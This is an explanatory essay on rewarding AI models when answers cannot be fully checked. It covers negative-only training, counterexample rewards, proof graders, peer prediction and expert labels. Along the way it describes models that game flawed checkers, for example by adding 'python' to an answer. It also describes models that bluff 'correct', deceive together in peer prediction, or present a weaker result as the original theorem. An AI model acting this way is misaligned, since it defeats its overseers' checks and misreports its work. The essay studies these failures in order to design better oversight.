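Ordinary training often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If a faulty program passes the example tests, GRPO makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

Xu and colleagues' alternative, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), never rewards an accepted answer. It only makes rejected answers less likely. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model now gives to a rejected answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability it gave before training. The loss for that answer, which training tries to reduce, is

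$$\ell(y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1 in the experiments. Reducing the loss means reducing $\pi(y)$, but the pressure to do so fades as the answer becomes rarer. If we set the pressure at 1 when the probability is unchanged, it falls to about 0.5 when the answer is 22,000 times less likely than before, and to about 0.1 when it is ten trillion times less likely. These ratios are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of a long answer is the product of thousands of smaller probabilities. The fading stops the method from distorting the model to suppress answers it would hardly ever give.

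Making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and a rejection gives no information about which others would be better. If every attempt at a problem failed, the model might just exchange one kind of failure for another. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of attempts that the check accepted. If it accepted $c$ of the $G$ attempts, the loss for that problem is

$$\frac{c}{G} \times \frac{1}{G}\sum_{\text{rejected } y} \ell(y).$$

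The models made 16 attempts at each problem. At the start of training, when every rejected answer has the same loss, the total pressure from a problem is proportional to the number of rejections times the share of acceptances. The product is $8 \times 8/16 = 4$ when half the attempts fail, and 3 when either 4 or 12 fail. When all 16 fail, the pressure is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Without weighting by the share of acceptances, those problems would have the most influence. Removing this weight lowered the larger model's average score from 52.1% to 49.4%.

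Accepted answers affect how strongly the model learns from a problem, although the method never treats any of them as correct. Wrong answers that the check fails to reject also count towards this weighting, so a lenient check makes a problem look easier than it is.

### Results on problems with known answers

Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. They also tested a compromise called w-Reinforce, which gives accepted answers a tenth of the weight of rejected ones.

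| Training | Smaller model, average of five sets | Larger model, average of five sets | Smaller model, olympiad | Larger model, olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| w-Reinforce | 50.7% | 48.8% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% | 75.3% | 76.5% |

NOPO did best in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set. GRPO was slightly better for the larger model on olympiad problems, probably because that model caught only 9% of its own wrong answers, which left NOPO with few rejections to learn from.

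The ranking changes if the model gets only one attempt. On CodeContests, the smaller model solved 25.0% of problems before training, 37.2% after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO made it slightly worse. With 512 attempts on CodeContests, it solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO. The GRPO result was below that of the untrained model. GRPO concentrates on answers the model already tends to give, while NOPO preserves more variety.

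Variety among 16 answers is useful to someone who can recognise the right one, but people with only one-sided checks often can't. They can still discard the answers their checks reject. This helps considerably on CodeContests, because only about 17% of the programs that passed the example tests after NOPO training were wrong.

The researchers tested the models on the same problems used in training, though during training the models received only the results of the partial checks. With NOPO, the smaller model also improved on problems it hadn't trained on. After training on CodeContests, it solved an average of 29.5% of problems in three other programming sets with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% without training.

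All these tasks have known answers, so the researchers could use full test suites and answer keys to calculate every score and to establish that the models were usually right when they rejected their own work. On a question that nobody can answer, a developer would have to assume that such rejections are usually right.

Rewarding wrong answers that pass a check sometimes does little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. Ignoring the checker's acceptances should therefore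 help most when the model can find and repeat a trick that fools the checker.

### Rewarding a model for finding errors

Developers can also train a model to look for errors, but they must decide how to reward it when it reports none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judge whether a program is correct. If a model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a computer can confirm the failure, but no set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct".

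Suppose "correct" always earns $b$, a working counterexample earns $r$, and the model's counterexamples to faulty programs work with probability $p$. On a faulty program, bluffing earns $b$ for certain and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Suppose a working counterexample earns a reward of 1, a failed one earns 0, and answering "correct" earns 0.8. If 70% of the counterexamples work, an honest attempt averages 0.7, so bluffing with "correct" earns a higher average reward. Raising the reward for a working counterexample to 1.5 brings the average for an honest attempt to 1.05, which is more than the bluff earns.

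The researchers tested this rule on logic problems, programs and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". With $p$ measured before training, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training improved the counterexamples quickly enough. At a ratio of 3, however, two models trained on programs became too suspicious, recognising only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

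### Graders for informal proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't check directly, so developers have trained language models to grade them. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. They then trained a model to predict these scores. If the model gave a proof $s'$ and the expert gave it $s$, the model's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

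This gives a grader credit for near misses, but like the unsquared penalty for weather forecasts, it isn't a proper scoring rule. A grader that is unsure whether the expert gave 1 or 0 scores best on average by giving the more likely mark, instead of one in between that would reflect its uncertainty.

A grader could also earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the mark. They then multiplied the grader's reward by this model's score. The checking model's average score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's marks remained as accurate as before.

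The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's mark plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model called perfect earned nothing, but the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earned 0.24. This rewarded the model for admitting failure, although a correct proof still earned far more.

Later in the project, software replaced the human markers. It collected many reports on each proof and kept the errors that the checking model confirmed. If no report contained a valid error, the proof got full marks. NOPO avoids this last step because it would mean treating a failure to find errors as evidence that there are none. The researchers found that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement, and experts confirmed that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International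 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Other developers use finer marks. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with marks from 0 to 7, the scale used at the IMO. Another model wrote a marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and limits some incomplete proofs to 5 points. The small model can therefore learn from an incomplete attempt, but the scheme has to specify in advance which steps count as progress.

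Even experts don't agree closely on such marks. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and asked two people to mark 48 of the altered solutions. The two markers gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the two people agreed with each other.

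Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, argue that developers shouldn't use a grader's marks to measure progress on a problem the grader can't solve. Such a grader may notice a gap but can't tell whether closing it takes one line or a new theory. A promising idea may lower the mark by exposing new difficulties. People have the same trouble, as with the gap in Kempe's proof, which looked small but took 86 years to close.

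### Mistakes that every check misses

Repeating a check helps only if the repetitions can catch different errors. Suppose half of all proofs are wrong, and a check catches 12.5% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. A proof that passes once has a 53% chance of being right. If it passes 16 independent checks, the chance rises to 89%. But if every repetition misses the same errors, the chance stays at 53%.

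*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews, eight from each of two related models, gave it full marks. The researchers later tested this rule and some looser ones on 300 proofs, using three models from other developers to decide which proofs were correct.

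| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews give full marks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Strictness made sense because accepting a wrong proof could end the search, while rejecting a correct one only delayed it and left the proof available for later use.

One wrong proof still passed all 16 reviews and eight more from a third related model. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. At the IMO, the system's own reviewers and the outside models both estimated its total at about 32, two points too high. The extra points came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave the proofs only one point each. Adding more models of the same general kind did not remove the shared mistakes.

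Repeated revision can make this worse, because a model that rewrites a proof in response to a grader's objections may remove only the errors the grader can detect. Dang and colleagues cite a test in which an earlier system's solutions to 28 of 30 problems got full marks from its own grader five times in a row. A grader with access to human solutions judged most of those solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a loophole in the instructions for the system's own grader.

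Their remedy is to turn a vague gap in a proof into a precise claim about what would have to be true for the proof to work. The system then tries to prove both that claim and its opposite, without showing the solver the original argument. If it proves the opposite, it has a specific reason to abandon the approach. With the same computing budget, their system scored 55% on a set of hard problems with this step and 34.3% without it.

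A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. *QED* (2026) reports that models sometimes weakened a conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. A grader that checks only for invalid steps will miss this error.

### Comparing models when people can't supply the answers

Developers normally compare models on questions with known answers, but that will become harder if models can solve problems that people can't check in full. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting an answer until a critic points out a specific error that a judge can confirm. A person who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

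1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models try to show that the answer is wrong or that the question makes no sense. If any of them succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. Each of the other models then answers the question, and its author either accepts the answer or points to an error.
4. If the author claims an error, the two models can debate it. Other models then judge the claim, and people decide if those judges disagree.

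Each model gets a score $\beta$ for answering questions and a score $\alpha$ for writing hard ones and finding errors. If $\delta$ is the extra difficulty of a particular question, the probability that model B successfully answers a question by model A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_B - \alpha_A - \delta)}}.$$

The researchers tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions. The answering scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as three conventional mathematics tests did. The order hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering, replaced people as the final judge. This suggests that confirming an error can be much easier than avoiding one, at least in mathematics.

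An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that involved GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate is encouraging, but two answers can share a mistake without contradicting each other. The agreement with conventional tests also comes from questions that existing methods can already check, so it can't show that the approach will work on ones they can't.

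### Vague answers and unranked survivors

An error check separates refuted answers from the rest but doesn't rank the answers within either group. Passing more checks, or harder ones, can make us more confident that an answer is true, but an empty answer such as "zero or more planets" will pass them all.

Training on errors alone may therefore favour answers that give a critic little to refute. Suppose a report makes ten specific claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing an error that a checker can confirm. The report will have no such errors about 60% of the time. A report that makes no definite claims will never have any, although it is much less useful. Applied to such reports, NOPO would sometimes suppress the specific one and never the vague one. Xu and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because a program has to produce an output and a puzzle needs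 a complete solution.

A model may also learn to avoid only the mistakes that are easy to confirm. A checker can show that a date in a history essay is wrong more easily than it can show that the essay overlooks the main cause of a war. Training may then reduce confirmed errors without making the essays better overall, just as a treatment can improve a surrogate endpoint without improving the patient's health.

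The opposite danger is discarding a valuable answer because of one error. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics that rejects a proof if it has one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approve of it. This is right if the question is whether the proof is valid. The system then decides separately whether to revise the proof or look for a new strategy, which requires judging how much of the argument is worth keeping.

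Marro and colleagues try to prevent vague answers by letting critics object that an answer is too obscure to check. The critic must identify the gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified major claim, and the answer loses if the objection succeeds. This removes the advantage of being vague, but it requires someone to judge how much explanation an answer needs. A counterexample can't settle that question, though it can show that a claim is false.

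## Rewarding AI by agreement or expert opinion

When answers pass every error check, a developer has to rely on judgment to rank them, either by comparing a model's answer with other models' answers or by asking human experts. The other models and the experts may not have the right answer either.

### Hubinger's comparison with the history of science

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, compares this problem with the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew beforehand, so he asks what made this possible and whether AI training could copy it. He names four mechanisms and gives each a counterpart in training.

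| How people make progress | Counterpart in AI training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: an idea solves a real problem or predicts an experiment | Reward results that a test can confirm | Very important, but some fields advance without new experiments |
| Peer review: researchers judge one another's work and award status | Reward answers that a trained grader, or the judge of a debate, prefers | Sceptical |
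| Long work in good faith: people care about a problem, spend years on it and share what they find | Let a model think for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer without the long thinking | Much progress comes from this, but nobody is sure how to turn it into a training method |
| Markets: investors pay for an idea before anyone knows whether it works | Train a model to make forecasts, then reward ideas that would change them | Works very well for people, and AI developers have hardly explored it |

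He doubts peer review because of the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results. He thinks whole fields learned to produce interesting findings by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. He accepts that peer review works in mathematics, where progress is easy to check, though people can still exaggerate a result's importance. A model trained against a grader is under the same kind of pressure, and it can make far more attempts than a scientist.

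Several people who replied to Hubinger agreed that science depends more on honest people than on its institutions. One had watched colleagues become less honest over the years, overselling their results and leaving out details, though they never quite lied. This person thought academia works mainly because it selects people who care unusually strongly about the truth. If so, the third mechanism is hard to copy, because developers can give a model more time to think but can't assume it has the motives that made the extra time useful to scientists.

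Markets are attractive because they reward an idea early. Suppose a forecasting model gives a drug a 30% chance of passing its trials, and a second model suggests a change to the molecule that raises the forecast to 50%. The second model can be rewarded at once, years before the trial ends. Until then, though, a misleading suggestion that raises the forecast by the same amount will earn the same reward. Real markets have also had trouble judging research. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) cites pooled data from several projects in which people bet on whether published findings would replicate, and the markets were right 52% of the time.

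In another reply, a commenter asked how any of this would help with philosophy. No experiment can settle whether future people's welfare counts as much as ours, so there is no outcome for rewarding a model or settling a market's bets. Hubinger himself distrusts peer review. The remaining option is long work in good faith, but that requires a model that is already well-intentioned and good at philosophy, and the commenter didn't think such a model existed. The commenter also worried that training on checkable tasks speeds up AI development more than AI safety research, which involves more questions that can't be checked. People might also come to trust a model that only seems to be good at philosophy.

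### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction is a more careful way of using agreement. It scores judges by how well their answers predict one another's. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the predictor, is used only to estimate how probable their answers are.

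1. The procedure picks one model as the source and another as the target.
2. The predictor estimates the probability of the target's answer, $P(A_t)$, without seeing the source's answer.
3. The predictor reads the source's answer and makes a new estimate, $P(A_t \mid A_s)$.
4. The source earns $\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$, which is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict.
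5. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and averages each model's scores as a source.

Language models can assign a probability to any text, so the method also works for long answers. Answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning.

Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The source and the target are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, so they agree in 68% of cases. Before reading the source's answer, the predictor gives a 50% probability to each answer the target might give. Afterwards, it gives 68% to the answer that matches the source's and 32% to the other. The source's reward is $\ln(0.68/0.5)$, or about 0.31, when the answers match, and $\ln(0.32/0.5)$, or about −0.45, when they don't.

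| What the source does | How often it matches the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its real answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of its real answer | 32% | −0.21 |

Honesty earns the most here, although nobody has checked a single answer.

### What the theorems guarantee

The general result assumes a *shared prior*: all the models, including the predictor, assign the same probability to every combination of answers. Under this assumption, if the others answer honestly, no model can raise its expected score by doing otherwise. Economists call this an equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, but none gives any model a higher expected score.

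Some of them may give the same score, however. If every model in the example swapped "yes" and "no", and the predictor knew it, their answers would still match in 68% of cases and each would still earn 0.07. A designer of markets for AI mathematics raised this problem in a reply to Hubinger and suggested a remedy. If experiments can settle even a few of the questions, and the results count towards the reward, a group that has agreed on a false code should earn less. The designer had not yet tested this. It would presumably also require that the models can't tell in advance which questions will be checked.

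"Honest" in the theorem means giving the answer the model actually reached. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake counts as honest, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The shared prior is unrealistic, since different developers train their models on different data. Qiu and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for models whose priors are random draws from one population. It uses a slightly different procedure, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Let $n$ be the number of models answering and $m$ the number of predictors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no model can gain more than $\epsilon$ by being dishonest if

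$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how strongly one model's answer can bear on another's, and $L_0$ limits how much the models' priors can differ. A large, varied group helps because a lie that would mislead one predictor is unlikely to mislead them all.

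The group may have to be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. An $L_0$ of 1 means that two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7. The formula then requires about 1,500 models and the same number of predictors. The main experiments used a handful of each, so their results don't follow from this theorem.

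### Peer prediction in practice

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 fields, from mathematics to law. They used the answer keys only to measure the results, not for scoring.

In the training experiment, the researchers first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. The scores came from four copies of a similar model, one of them instructed to deceive, and from a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on a judge model's ratings of each answer worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

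The same training had little effect on an undamaged model. The method seems to have brought back knowledge the damaged model already had, which is useful against deception but doesn't show that a model can learn anything new from agreement.

Large predictors did worse than small ones. The next table shows how strongly the scores correlated with correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a yes-or-no result.

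| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's honesty hardly matters, but a weak juror depends on the informant, so a lie does obvious damage. Judges, by contrast, did badly when they were weak. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times a judge's size, the judge was worse than random guessing at telling who was honest, while peer prediction still worked at a size difference of more than 100 times. But with the largest predictor, peer prediction on average gave higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones, so a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose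 the predictor.

The results also varied widely by subject. Models' average peer prediction scores had a correlation with their real accuracy of 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked best in fields where developers often have other ways to check answers. The researchers suspect that models' priors differ more outside the sciences.

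### When the models share mistakes

The theorems cover a single model that deceives while the others stay honest, but not models that deceive together. In groups of four copies of one model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive and the predictor had 7 billion parameters. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

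Models trained on the same data can also share mistakes without intending to deceive. Such correlated errors undermine peer prediction, just as they undermined Dawid and Skene's method for rating doctors. In the earlier example, doctors A and B, who share a textbook, are each right 60% of the time and agree in 68% of cases. C, who is independent, is right 80% of the time but agrees with each of them in only 56%. Even if the predictor uses the exact rates, A and B each average 0.037 and C averages 0.007, so the most accurate doctor gets the lowest score.

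C could score higher by agreeing with A and B more often. Suppose C also knows what the textbook says and starts repeating it. C's answers will then match A's and B's in 68% of cases, and C's score will rise to 0.066 once the predictor has learned this. But C will be right only 60% of the time, down from 80%.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can usually predict worse-informed ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This helps when the mistakes follow from the difficulty of the problem, but it doesn't help C, who can't infer the textbook's errors from the right answer. The researchers found that the method also worked with groups of models from different developers, so it doesn't depend only on copies of one model giving similar answers. But those models may still have been trained on many of the same books and websites.

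### Asking researchers which proposals are better

Human experts can supply information that a group of similar models lacks, but they disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers will prefer. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

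Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that discussion. Random preferences would agree half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
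|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more overall. Agreement rose only for opinions they were confident in, so discussion may have made them better at knowing which of their opinions others would share. But that increase is based on only 65 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed 41% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest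 models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to do this, but the models often did. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

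In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that only the people had talked to each other, and that they had barely beaten chance before doing so. One of the researchers behind the paper replied that extra thinking time should help a model as much as a staged conversation, but agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader worked out that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had given a considered opinion.

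Models also tend to judge too generously. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Leading models approved 74% of the weak proposals. Stricter instructions mostly made the models reject more of the good proposals. A model trained on such verdicts would learn little about which ideas are sound.

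### What an expert label measures

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in *TASTE* and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work. Discussion can correct both kinds of mistake. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, which an experiment might eventually settle. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Experiments can't settle these disagreements, just as measurements can't determine which errors should count most when we rank false theories.

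Even if every pair has a right answer, imperfect labels limit what a score can show. Suppose that the person who supplied the labels and the researchers who checked them are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability $a$, the formula for two doctors' agreement gives

$$(2a-1)^2 = 2 \times 0.77 - 1 = 0.54,$$

so each is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match only 87% of the labels. Any model that consistently scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers also share mistakes, they are right less often than 87%, and a perfect model would score lower still.

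A label may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Lee describes models trained to predict whether psychology findings "replicate". The labels came from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated about a hundred published studies and reported the results in several ways.

| Meaning of "replicated" | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction | 36% |
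| The team that repeated the study judged that it had replicated | 39% |
| The original effect was within the new study's margin of error | 47% |
| The two studies' combined data showed a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

The same evidence can fail the first definition and meet the last. Suppose an effect is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The original study finds an effect of 2.5 standard errors, and a new study of the same size finds 1.5. By the first definition, the new study fails to replicate the original. But the combined effect is $(2.5 + 1.5)/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8 standard errors, so together the studies support the original claim.

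The models were trained on the teams' judgments, which nearly always followed the first definition. Their creators nevertheless described them as predicting replicability and suggested using them to assess confidence in findings, though the combined data would suit that purpose better. Lee calls this "inference by false ascent", in which people give a narrow measure a broader name and then use it for everything the name covers. A developer who trains a model on the labels from *TASTE* and calls the result "research judgment" would risk the same mistake, because the labels record ten people's preferences among short, machine-written proposals.

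### Experts judging finished work

Experts who know a task well may give more reliable verdicts than people who have spent ten minutes on a proposal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent takes on the main question of a good, still unpublished research paper, and that paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each of two papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Agents built on a second model failed in the same ways.

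The authors knew these questions far better than an ordinary reviewer, and the agents couldn't look up the results because the papers were unpublished. But someone who has spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one, and two papers are a small sample.

The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own work, by the standards it applies to its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of model capabilities, met Epoch's standard for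 an employee.

An employer's grade has a clearer meaning than a general rating of quality because it records whether the employer would accept the work. The grade also depends on what that employer values.

### What a finished report leaves out

Reviewers usually see only the final report, and some faults don't show in it. One scientist who replied to Hubinger had been made to cut lines from research papers, such as an explanation that the team had used one chemical instead of another because it was cheaper. A reader of the shortened paper would have no reason to suspect that cost had influenced the choice.

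*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives a simple argument that better reviewers can't fully solve this. Two research projects could produce identical reports that both omit a certain measurement. If the first project's approved plan required that measurement and the second's didn't, only the first report is defective, but a reviewer who sees only the reports must judge them the same.

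Suppose a plan calls for 24 runs of an experiment, but four crash and the report covers only the other 20. If a new method beat the old one in 15 of them, readers will see a success rate of 75%, even though the method succeeded in only 62.5% of the planned runs. The 20 results may be consistent with one another, so readers couldn't detect the omission from the report alone.

Waks and Glocker also tried this on a small scale. They wrote eight sound study packages and a faulty version of each, then asked 18 AI models to judge them without seeing the approved plans. When a package contradicted itself, for example by claiming that a result applied everywhere although the evidence came from one site, between 16 and 18 of the models detected the contradiction. When something was missing, only one or two detected the omission. The models never declared a faulty package sound, but they often declined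 to give a verdict, even on the sound ones.

A program that compared each package with its approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. The comparison wasn't fair, because Waks and Glocker had given the program the rule for the particular fault in each package. Still, the test suggests that a reviewer needs records of what the researcher planned and did, and AI systems seldom provide them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

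Waks and Glocker therefore propose that people approve a plan before an AI agent starts work, and that a program then checks the agent's records against it. The agent must not be able to alter the plan or the records. This is another one-sided check, since a study can follow its plan exactly and still reach a false conclusion. Rewarding agents for passing it also gives them a reason to propose plans that are easy to follow. Somebody still has to judge whether a plan is worth approving, and the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on such questions only slightly more often than chance before discussing them.
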